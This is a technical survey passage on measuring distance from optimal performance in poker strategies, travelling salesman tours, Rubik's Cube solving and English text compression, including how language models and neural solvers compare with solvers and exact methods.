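No strategy guarantees A more than 1.5 chips, because B can hold A to that average by calling half of the bets. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which bluffing and checking with a losing hand earn A the same amount. As Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, this must hold for any actions an equilibrium mixes, since otherwise the player would gain by choosing the better one more often. Whether A is playing well therefore depends on how often it bluffs, not on any single bluff.

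In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is optimal in the sense that no opponent can beat it in the long run if the players alternate seats.

### Exploitability

Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors with 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. An opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for a gain of 0.10 per round. Always throwing rock breaks even, and always throwing scissors loses 0.10. Paper is the best reply, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.10.

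In two-player poker, the seats have different values, so *RSD-Poker* (2026) defines distance from an unbeatable strategy as the average of what the player in each seat could gain by switching to the best reply. Researchers usually give the result in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

### Solving limit hold'em

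In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, all players share five public cards, and there are four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of bets and caps the number of raises. With two players, it has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, where situations a player can't tell apart count as one.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, announced a nearly perfect strategy for this game, which their program Cepheus plays. They used a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which a program plays against itself and learns from what it could have done better:

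1. Both players start by choosing among their available actions at random.
2. For every decision point, the program calculates how much more or less each action would have earned than the player's current mixture. It weights the difference by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point.
3. It adds the result to a running total for each action, called the action's *regret*.
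4. In the next round, each player chooses actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret and drops the others.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and averages each player's strategies over all rounds. The averages approach an equilibrium.

For example, a player who starts with equal probabilities against the 40–30–30 opponent has a regret of +0.10 for paper, 0 for rock and −0.10 for scissors, so it switches entirely to paper. If the opponent learns the same way, it then shifts toward scissors. The two players keep adjusting to each other, but their average strategies approach one third for each shape.

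The method is practical because it stores regrets for individual decisions rather than for complete strategies. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has 288 decision points but more than 10^86 complete deterministic strategies.

CFR+, the variant that solved limit hold'em, keeps every regret at or above zero, so an action that looked bad for a long time can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. Bowling's team also used the final strategy instead of the average one, because it turned out to be less exploitable. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors.

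The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand, or about a thousandth of a big blind. An extended article, also called *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), explains why it calls the game "essentially" solved. In its example, someone plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, always using the best possible counter-strategy. The standard deviation of a single hand is about 5 big blinds, so the standard deviation of the lifetime average is about 0.64 mbb. With an expected gain of 0.986 mbb per hand, this player would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind. A lifetime of play therefore could not distinguish the strategy from a perfect one at 95% confidence, though a fast computer could play enough hands to do so.

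This is a weak solution. A strong solution is not well defined for poker, because the value of a later position depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how the opponent has been playing.

### Match results and the worst case

Bowling and colleagues also measured older limit programs in two ways, by their exploitability and by their losses to Cepheus. Both are in mbb.

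| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008. That version's worst-case loss was more than ten times its loss to Cepheus. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did, but it was far more exploitable. Its developers had solved the game in fragments, which allowed a more detailed strategy but removed the guarantee that the fragments fit together.

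People have also played Cepheus on a public website. The researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half, so that luck in the ranking would not affect the result. The top fifth lost 87 mbb and the bottom fifth lost 225. The players were volunteers, not necessarily professionals, and their exploitability is unknown because calculating it would require knowing what each of them would do in every situation.

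### No-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the version used in competitions has more than 10^160 decision points. Until about 2016, the best programs solved a much smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then matched each real situation to the nearest one in the small game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how exploitable no-limit poker programs were. After each of a program's actions, their *local best response* uses the program's strategy to update the probability of every hand the program could hold. It then chooses the most profitable action, assuming nobody will bet again. Because it follows the rules of poker, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

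The local best response played against Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and two older Hyperborean programs. The competition's winner did not take part. Each of the four programs lost at least 3,300 mbb per hand, more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Fewer than 24 mbb had separated the top three programs in the competition. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to the local best response, about 4,000 mbb per hand compared with Act1's 3,300.

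Most of the losses came from treating different hands as the same. A fifth program distinguished every hand, but its weakness was that it considered only a few bet sizes. When restricted to those bet sizes, the local best response lost 536 mbb to the program, although a full search found a strategy that won 90 mbb under the same restriction. A program that the local best response fails to beat may therefore still be exploitable. With 56 bet sizes, the local best response won 2,403 mbb.

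The next generation of programs, including DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, calculated much of their strategy during play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Libratus outplayed champions in 2017 with large bets that top players did not use at the time. The victory did not establish an upper limit on how much a stronger opponent could win against Libratus. DeepStack's developers reported in 2017 that the local best response lost to their program. DeepStack did much better than Slumbot on this test, but the result doesn't prove that it was close to equilibrium.

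Pluribus beat professionals in six-player poker. An exact equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average in two-player poker, but not when there are more players. Pluribus's distance from an unbeatable strategy is therefore undefined.

Researchers can calculate exact exploitability for the last stages of a no-limit hand, much as tablebases give exact values for chess endings. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues did so for two situations after the last public card, with a limited choice of bet sizes. After limited training, Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to approximate regret minimisation, was exploitable for 0.86% of the pot in one situation and 0.36% in the other. In *Abstraction Agent* (2026), a language model chose the features a solver used to group similar hands. In two endgames that begin one card earlier, its choices reduced exploitability by up to 62% compared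 with a standard grouping by hand strength.

### Language models against solvers

GTO Wizard sells poker training software built around a solver that approximates equilibrium play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against the solver, with a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested newer models against the same opponent. It also gave the models a library of rules, written by poker experts, that describes each situation and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions.

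| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| Expert rules without a language model | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| Slumbot | 194 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Always folding | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

The improvement since GPT-4 is large. For scale, Provost and colleagues estimate that a strong professional usually wins about 50 mbb against ordinary opponents. Some remaining errors are elementary. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were of the same suit. Both studies date from the first half of 2026, so current models may do better.

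These losses are only lower bounds on exploitability. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that lose money even against a perfect opponent from reasonable actions chosen with the wrong frequency. Their benchmark detects only the first kind, because the solver doesn't adapt to its opponent. The 40–30–30 player would pass a similar test in rock-paper-scissors, because an equilibrium player breaks even against everyone. Slumbot lost 194 mbb to GTO Wizard, but its 2016 version lost about 20 times as much to the local best response. GPT-5.5's smaller loss therefore doesn't show that it is closer to equilibrium than Slumbot.

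The language models' frequencies seem poor. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues asked eight language model set-ups for the probability of each action in given situations. The models' most likely action matched the solver's 57% of the time. Giving the models rules derived from the solver's strategy raised agreement to 76%. Giving them the solver's numerical summaries without such rules made their probabilities less accurate.

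Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three small open models on toy games for which a nearly exact equilibrium is known. The models had 12 to 14 billion parameters and were set to give their most likely answer. The model always took the same action, whatever it held, in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium action depended on the situation. The result may not apply to larger models.

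Several public rankings avoid solvers altogether. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* rates 17 models by their results against one another at a ten-seat table.

### Why an unbeatable strategy may win less

In the simplified betting game, suppose B calls every bet. A's equilibrium strategy still earns 1.5 chips, but A could earn 2 by never bluffing. If B notices and starts to fold, never bluffing earns only 1. An equilibrium player gives up the extra half chip to guard against that response. Against a table of players who always call, a player who never bluffs would finish ahead of the equilibrium player despite being more exploitable.

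Perfect chess players face a similar choice among drawing moves. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy in poker wins money from weak players instead of only breaking even. Some mistakes, such as folding a very strong hand, lose money against any opponent, which is why Cepheus beats people without adapting to them.

Some recent programs try to exploit weak opponents while staying safe against strong ones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes one that uses earlier hands to exploit weak opponents in two toy games and still plays robustly against equilibrium strategies. For no-limit hold'em, Li (2026) built a program that shifts between a balanced strategy and an exploitative one according to its model of the opponent. It did not beat Slumbot, although the local best response had won about 4 big blinds per hand against an earlier version of Slumbot. The local best response had direct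 access to Slumbot's strategy, while Li's program had to infer it from the hands it played against Slumbot.

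## Travelling salesman tours and Rubik's Cube: how far from the shortest solution

The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Unlike a perfect poker strategy, which has to hold up against every opponent, a tour is judged only by its length. For many maps, researchers can prove that a tour is the shortest possible, or that it is within a tiny fraction of the shortest length.

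### How to prove that a tour is the shortest

A large map has too many tours to check them all. For a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, the number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998*. The proof that a tour is the shortest relies instead on a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. A tour exactly as long as the bound is optimal.

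Researchers get a first bound by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its rules. They give each link between two cities a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it doesn't. At first they require only that the values at each city add up to two, for one link in and one link out. Linear programming then finds the values with the lowest total length. Every real tour obeys these looser rules, so no tour can be shorter than that total.

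Suppose six towns form two mirror-image triangles with sides of 1 kilometre, and the triangles' facing sides are 10 kilometres apart. The rule about values allows a separate loop around each triangle, so the first bound is only 6 kilometres. But a real tour has to cross from one triangle to the other and come back, so we add a rule that the values of the links between them must total at least two. The two crossings then add at least 20 kilometres and the other four links at least 4 kilometres, which raises the bound to 24 kilometres. A tour of that length exists, so it is the shortest.

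An extra rule of this kind is called a *cutting plane*. It excludes some false solutions but no real tours. On large maps the false solutions often contain fractions, such as half of one link and half of another, and the program keeps adding cutting planes to remove them. When these stop helping much, the program *branches*, which means it picks a link and computes separate bounds for the tours that use it and the tours that don't. It discards a group once the group's bound shows that no tour in it is shorter than the best one known. When no groups remain, the best known tour is optimal. If the program stops early, the lowest remaining bound still limits how much the best known tour could be improved.

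### The largest proofs

In March 2025, William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and two colleagues finished proving that their tour of the Korean bars was the shortest possible. It is the largest map based on road travel times that anyone has solved. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Helsgaun's program LKH, which repeatedly replaces a few links in a tour with better ones, found a tour only 0.09% longer than the optimum within an hour. The next day Helsgaun found the optimal tour by merging 47 LKH tours, though nobody yet knew it was optimal. The whole computation, including the proof, took three months and about 44 years of processor time.

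The same group has solved a larger problem with straight-line distances, a tour of 119,614 stars. The University of Waterloo's *hyg119614* cautions that the map really splits into two problems, because 10,215 of the stars lie on a distant outer sphere. The university's *hyg109399* reports that the tour of the remaining 109,399 stars took only 127.7 days of processor time to solve. A tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years, so the number of stops is a poor guide to difficulty. The university's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a map of just 33,708 cities as unsolved, with a gap of about 0.03% between the best tour and the best bound.

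For larger maps, the team can prove only that a tour is close to optimal. Their tour of 250,000 stars is 979,419.1 parsecs long. The University of Waterloo's *250,000 Stars* gives a lower bound of 979,414.0 parsecs from linear programming, which branching raised to 979,414.9. That left a gap of 4.2 parsecs, or 0.0004%. Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* gives proved gaps of 0.0007% for two million stars, 0.003% for ten million and 0.38% for 1.33 billion.

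The best-known world-scale travelling salesman problem is a map of 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases. Yuichi Nagata found the best known tour in October 2025. It is about 7.516 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. The best lower bound on the optimal length, from 2007, shows that the tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, or about 3,540 kilometres.

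Most of that gap probably comes from a weak bound rather than a poor tour. Improvements since May 2009 have shortened the record by only 122 kilometres in total. LKH tours of the Korean bars and of 40,426 Japanese shops also later turned out to be optimal. But the slow progress is limited evidence, because the recent record-holders built on one another's tours, which may therefore share the same flaws.

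### Hand-designed programs and neural networks

A program can find a good tour without proving that it is the shortest. Researchers have trained neural networks to find short tours, either by choosing one city after another or by repeatedly rebuilding parts of an existing tour. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with LKH and two simple rules on 228 standard test maps. The nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest unvisited city, while random insertion adds cities in random order, placing each where it lengthens the tour least. The table gives average gaps to the best-known tours. L2R and DRHG are neural solvers.

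| Method | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Average time, largest maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% | 23 seconds |
| Random insertion | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% | 9 seconds |
| L2R | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% | 2.6 minutes |
| DRHG | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% | 50 minutes |
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 4 hours |

DRHG was the most accurate neural solver, but its gap on the largest maps was more than 50 times LKH's. DRHG was faster than LKH on those maps but slower on maps with fewer than 1,000 cities, where it took about 13 minutes and LKH took 8 seconds.

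Neural solvers get better results on the maps their developers usually test, where cities are scattered evenly at random, as in the training data. On such maps, DRHG came within 0.42% of LKH with 1,000 cities and 1.80% with 10,000. Another network, GenSCO, came within 0.033% with 1,000 random cities but had an average gap of 35% on the standard maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, worse than the nearest-neighbour rule. Ba and colleagues switched off a step that refines GenSCO's finished tours, which may explain part of that drop.

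Gaps also grow with map size when the type of map stays the same. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), one network's gap rose from 0.20% with 100 cities to 1.36% with 1,000. A much smaller network's gap rose from 0.90% to 3.51%, so using a larger network reduced the gap but did not stop it from growing with map size. *Empowering Targeted Neighborhood Search via Hyper Tour for Large-Scale TSP* (2025) reports gaps of 2.2% to 3.7% for a neural method designed for large maps.

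In psychology experiments, people who draw a short tour through 10 or 20 points by eye typically come within a few percent of the optimal length. The gap grows with the number of points. Programs find the exact optimum for 10 or 20 points in a fraction of a second.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a program that finds tours, and the results depend heavily on what kind of program it is allowed to write. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), a small model wrote rules for choosing the next city, and the best rule had an average gap of 10.26% on 15 standard maps. That is close to random insertion's result on small maps. Such a rule never revises its earlier choices, so it is at a disadvantage against a program like LKH, which works mostly by revising its tour.

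Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, gave language models more freedom by using coding agents that could edit, run and test whole programs. In one task, the agents tried to improve EAX, a leading hand-designed program that keeps a population of tours and combines links from pairs of them. The final test used 21 maps with 21,215 to 47,608 cities and allowed an hour per run.

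With its original population of 300 tours, EAX had an average gap of 2.24%. All four agents greatly reduced this gap, and the best modified version, by Kimi K3, reached 0.0144%. But the researchers got 0.0143% just by reducing the original program's population to 100. The larger population probably takes more than an hour to converge on maps of this size.

The agents had developed their versions on smaller maps, with 5,087 to 19,402 cities. All four versions beat the 100-tour version of EAX on those maps, and GPT-6 Astra's was the best, with a gap of 0.0035%. In the final test, its version was the worst of the four, with a gap of 0.0734%, mostly because of the two largest maps. Its changes seem to have suited the map sizes it developed them on.

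Three of the agents also wrote programs from scratch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best result, a gap of 0.40%, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.73% and GLM-5.3 with 2.20%. None of their 630 runs matched a best-known tour. GPT-6 Astra was not tested on this task, so the results may understate what the strongest models could do in late 2026.

Even so, the 0.40% gap is less than a tenth of DRHG's on maps of 10,000 to 100,000 cities, with similar time per map. The two tests used different hardware and different selections of maps, but drew the maps from the same public collections. For now, a language model seems to do better by writing a conventional search program than neural networks do by building the tours themselves.

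### What is left to gain

On a 1,000-kilometre route, the tuned EAX's 0.0143% gap amounts to 143 metres, while the best program an agent wrote from scratch would add 4 kilometres. A delivery company might care about 4 kilometres, but traffic would usually matter more than 143 metres. Shortening the best tours further would therefore have almost no practical value on ordinary maps of up to tens of thousands of cities.

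There is much more room to save time. The computation for the Korean tour spent longer choosing each branch, comparing 16 ways to split the problem. It needed only 2,121 subproblems, compared with 386,025 for a smaller tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, and used less than half the processor time. Cook cautions that the Korean map may have been a lucky case. But if the method works as well on other maps, proofs that now take decades of processor time could become much faster.

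Small changes to the task can also bring back a gap in quality. When several vehicles share the deliveries and each can carry only a limited load, the best hand-designed program that Ba and colleagues tested on large maps was on average 1.58% worse than the best-known solutions. They tested it on only six such maps, and the best-known solutions may not be optimal, so the true gap may be larger.

### Rubik's Cube and the 20-move limit

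Solving Rubik's Cube in the fewest moves also means finding a shortest path, from a scrambled position to the solved one. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions. In 2010, Tomas Rokicki and three colleagues proved that 20 moves are always enough, counting any turn of one face as a single move. Mathematicians already knew of a position that needs 20, so the limit can't be lower.

Rokicki's team divided the positions into 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each. Many sets were mirror images or rotations of others, so about 56 million were enough to cover every position. For each position in those sets, the program looked for a solution of 20 moves or fewer and stopped when it found one, without checking whether a shorter one existed. This saved much work, but the computation still took about 35 years of processor time.

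The 20-move limit is for the worst case. Most positions need only 17 or 18 moves, so a 20-move solution is usually not the shortest. To grade a solver, researchers need the shortest solution for each test position. Conventional programs can find it using large precomputed tables.

DeepCubeA, a solver from 2019, learned to estimate how far a position is from the solved cube and used the estimates to guide a search. In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) compared it with later solvers, including their own, CayleyPy, on the same 1,000 scrambled cubes. The lengths below count a half-turn as two moves, so they can exceed 20.

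| Solver | Shortest solutions found | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | 60.3% | 21.50 |
| EfficientCube | 69.6% | 21.26 |
| CayleyPy, one network | 97.3% | 20.691 |
| CayleyPy, 26 networks | 98.4% | 20.669 |
| Exact solver | 100% | 20.637 |

DeepCubeA missed the shortest solution on about four cubes in ten, yet its solutions were only 4% too long on average. With this way of counting, every solution of a given position has an even number of moves or every one has an odd number. A solution that isn't the shortest is therefore at least two moves too long. The averages imply that nearly all of DeepCubeA's misses were by exactly two moves, and that all 16 of CayleyPy's were. (One passage by Chervov and colleagues gives CayleyPy's success rate as 97.6%, but the average length fits only 98.4%.)

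CayleyPy trains a neural network on random scrambles to predict how many random turns produced a position, which gives a rough measure of its distance from the solution. To solve a cube, the program tries every move from a set of positions, keeps the resulting positions that the network rates closest to the solution, and repeats. Keeping 2^24 positions at each step instead of 2^18, or 64 times as many, raised the share of solutions that were the shortest possible from 75.4% to 97.3%. Using 26 networks and taking the best answer shortened the solutions for only 11 more cubes out of 1,000, by two moves each.

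The smaller 2×2×2 cube has few enough positions for an exact search to find every shortest solution, and learned solvers find solutions just as short. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) describes a solver that did this while keeping one-sixteenth as many positions at each step as CayleyPy needed.

The optimum is unknown for larger cubes. CayleyPy's solutions for the 4×4×4 cube average 46.51 moves, shorter than the best entries in a 2023 contest with more than a thousand teams. Chervov and colleagues note that this is below 48, the conjectured number of moves for the hardest position, but this is weak evidence that the solutions are near-optimal, since an average should be below the maximum anyway. For very large cubes, *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (2026) proves a guarantee that still allows solutions more than twice as long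 as necessary.

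## English text: how close compression is to the limit

Lossless compression shrinks a file so that a program can still restore it exactly. For a large travelling salesman problem, researchers have both a tour and a length that no tour can beat, so they can put a limit on how much shorter the tour could get. Each new compressor likewise shows that an English text fits into a certain number of bits, but nobody has proved a useful lower bound on that number.

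### The source coding limit

A compressor saves space by giving likely symbols short codes and unlikely symbols long ones. If a model assigns a symbol the probability q, the ideal code is −log2 q bits long, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. A language model's symbols are usually *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and it predicts each token from the text before it. Training a language model minimises the total of these code lengths, as *tufazip* (He, 2026) explains.

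Suppose a source produces symbol x with probability p(x), but the code relies on a model's estimate q(x). The average code length is

L = −Σ p(x) log2 q(x).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log2 p(x) splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x) + Σ p(x) log2 (p(x)/q(x)).

Average code length equals the entropy of the source, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the model's error. Because the divergence is never negative, no lossless code can average less than the entropy. Claude Shannon proved this *source coding limit* in 1948.

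The coin from the first section, which lands heads 90% of the time, has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss. If a model predicts heads with 80% probability, encoding each head takes 0.322 bits and each tail takes 2.322. The average is 0.522 bits per toss, about 11% above the entropy.

No code can use half a bit for a single toss, but *arithmetic coding* avoids the problem by encoding the whole sequence as one number. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities, so with a correct model heads gets 90% of the interval and tails 10%. It keeps the part that matches the first toss, divides that part in the same way for the second toss, and so on. After heads, heads, tails, the interval has a width of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Any number inside it identifies the sequence, and writing one down takes −log2 0.081 = 3.6 bits plus a little for rounding.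 According to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), the total for a long sequence is within a couple of bits of the ideal. Almost all further improvement must therefore come from better predictions.

For an artificial source, we can calculate that room exactly. Suppose a program has to learn the coin's bias as it goes. A standard rule is to predict heads with probability (h + ½)/(n + 1) after h heads in n tosses. Over n tosses, this rule provably uses at most ½ log2 n + 1 bits more than the best fixed prediction. For a million tosses, that is at most 11 extra bits on top of about 469,000, so this simple program is practically optimal on this source.

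The same program does very badly on a source that strictly alternates between heads and tails. That source has an entropy rate of zero, but the program only counts heads and tails, so it keeps giving each a probability of roughly 50% and uses about one bit per toss. A program that compresses one source almost perfectly may therefore compress another badly.

### Why the gap for English is unknown

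Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so a test can measure only the sum of entropy and model error. If a model averages 0.8 bits per character, the entropy could be 0.8 and the model perfect, or the entropy could be 0.5 and the model error 0.3. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) note in *Information Capacity* that the true distribution of any source can only be approximated. A better compressor lowers the upper bound on the entropy, but its result doesn't show how much further the bound can fall.

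The proof of the upper bound in *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the statistics of the language don't drift and that one sufficiently long text is representative of the whole. The model also must not have seen the test passage in training. Otherwise it may reproduce the passage from memory, and a low score would be weak evidence of how far English can be compressed.

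### From guessing games to language models

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. A person read part of a passage and guessed the next character until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. The alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, so random text would need 4.75 bits per character.

An identical twin of the player, guessing in the same order, could rebuild the passage from a list of how many guesses each character took, so the text's entropy can't be higher than the list's. Shannon put the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when players had 100 characters of context. The upper figure holds for any player, but the lower one assumes that people guess in the best possible order, which nobody can check.

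A person's guesses show which character they consider most likely but not how confident they are, so in 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next character. If each of the 27 symbols pays 27 to 1, a player does best in the long run by dividing the money in proportion to the true probabilities, and the growth of the player's capital gives an estimate of the entropy. Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to capital growing about elevenfold with every character.

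Language models provide probabilities directly. Valmeekam and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, to predict a million tokens of Wikipedia text in the same 27-symbol alphabet. The resulting upper bound was 0.709 bits per character, though results for separate batches of 100,000 tokens varied noticeably. They warned that the model's training data probably included Wikipedia articles, so they also tested a book that Project Gutenberg had released on 25 May 2023, and the bound rose to about 0.85.

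The second figure is better for comparison with people, and it is still about 0.45 bits below Cover and King's estimate. The passages were different, so the exact gap means little, but a fairly small model from 2023 probably already predicted English better than people do.

### A floor that may not be fixed

Researchers usually describe the limit for English with a single number, its *entropy rate*, the average entropy per character in very long texts. This number is most useful if predictions stop improving after a certain amount of context. Shannon thought that happened at around 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fit an entropy per character that falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters. If that continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero, and a text four times as long would contain only twice as much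 information.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) used four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to measure the average code length for the next token after different amounts of real text. On web pages, the code length was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Results from three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters of context. The decline was similar on English Wikipedia, but poetry was harder to compress and its code length seemed to level off.

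The decline was much slower than Shannon's short passages suggested, so the results don't confirm Hilberg's formula. They are compatible with his more general idea that the number of bits needed per character might eventually approach zero. If so, a limit for English would have to be stated for a given length of text as well as a given type.

One weakness of this evidence is that the models are imperfect. A model might fail to use all the information in the nearest hundred characters, then gradually make up for it as it picks up the writer's style. Its code length would keep falling even if an ideal predictor's had already leveled off. The four models disagreed considerably below 100 characters, so at least some of them miss short-range patterns.

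Scheibner and colleagues also found evidence of long-range structure in English that doesn't depend on any model. They counted pairs of characters at fixed distances and found weak statistical links across thousands of characters. These links don't prove that an ideal predictor would keep gaining from more context. They might arise, for example, because every part of a page reflects the same topic, and a reader who had identified the topic would learn little from reading further back. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that under this explanation the remaining entropy would be less than half a bit per character.

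### Two recent attempts to estimate entropy

An ordinary language model predicts each token from only the text before it. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) added a second network that reads the whole passage and compresses it into a short summary. The main model predicts each token from this summary and the preceding text. A decoder would need to receive the summary too, so the summary's size counts toward the total compressed size.

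On passages that filled the models' context window, an ordinary model needed 3.77 bits per token after training on 13 billion tokens. The new design needed 4.11, counting its summary at eight bits per number. After 33 billion tokens, the ordinary model needed 3.68 and the new design 3.81. Badger and Neligeorge predicted that their design would overtake the ordinary model at about 46 billion tokens. If it does, it could give a tighter upper bound on entropy for the same amount of computation, though still only an upper bound, because its total also includes the model's error.

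The same study cites some of the lowest published figures for large models. On a difficult collection of excerpts from the Pile, a widely used set of texts, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters needed 0.54 bits per byte and DeepSeek V3 needed 0.55. In plain English text, a byte is usually one character. Both models were released in 2024, so newer ones probably do better.

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the entropy of English from the structure of texts. They first measured it in the usual way, using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which needed 3.69 bits per token on 925 short stories from Reddit. Assuming three to four characters per token, they got 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character, which fits Shannon's rough figure of one bit. Scheibner and colleagues measured four to five characters per token for their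 models, which would lower the result to 0.74 to 0.92.

Zhong and colleagues then had a language model divide each story into at most four meaningful parts, and keep dividing each part in the same way until it reached single tokens. The sizes of the parts were close to what random division would produce. The researchers calculated that random division has an entropy of about 3.6 bits per token, which is close to the measured value. Children's stories fitted a model with fewer parts at each level, while poetry fitted one with more, and the measured entropy also increased from children's stories to poetry.

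This method comes closer than the others to suggesting a lower bound on the entropy of English. If a text fully determines how it divides into parts, the divisions can't have more entropy than the texts. But the argument works only if real divisions are as random as the model assumes. They could have part sizes similar to the model's and still follow patterns that make them less random, so the close match could be a coincidence.

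The type of text also has a large effect on compression. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) reports that a language model was in some cases less than half as effective on unstructured English data as on plain English. A single figure for "the entropy of English" doesn't show these differences.

### The "irreducible loss" in scaling laws

The extrapolated floor described in the first section is called the *irreducible loss*. Researchers who vary the amount of training data as well as the size of the model often fit the prediction errors, or *losses*, to a formula such as

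L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Many researchers interpret the floor, E, as the entropy of the text.

To see how E is estimated, suppose training data is plentiful and models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have losses of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.64 bits per byte. The first tenfold increase in size reduced the loss by 0.10, and the second reduced it by 0.06, or 60% as much. If every later reduction is also 60% of the one before, all future reductions add up to 0.09, and the floor, E, is 0.55. If the largest model's loss were 0.65 instead, the reductions would halve each time and the floor would be 0.60, so a change of 0.01 in one measurement moves the estimated floor by 0.05.

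Real fits use many more models, which reduces the effect of measurement noise. They still assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest model, which no theorem guarantees. E also includes any error that stayed the same across all the experiments. For example, if all the models had the same limited context, E would include the error from not seeing earlier text, and a different design could get below E.

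From their fit, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that recent web text can't be compressed below about 0.46 bits per byte. Llama and DeepSeek scored 0.54 and 0.55 on different text, so subtracting 0.46 from those scores doesn't show how much the models could still improve.

### Compression records

A model that has memorised a text could compress it to almost nothing. Compression contests prevent this by adding the size of the program, including any stored model, to the size of the compressed file. In the best-known contest, the Hutter Prize, contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, using less than 10 gigabytes of memory and less than 50 hours of computing time.

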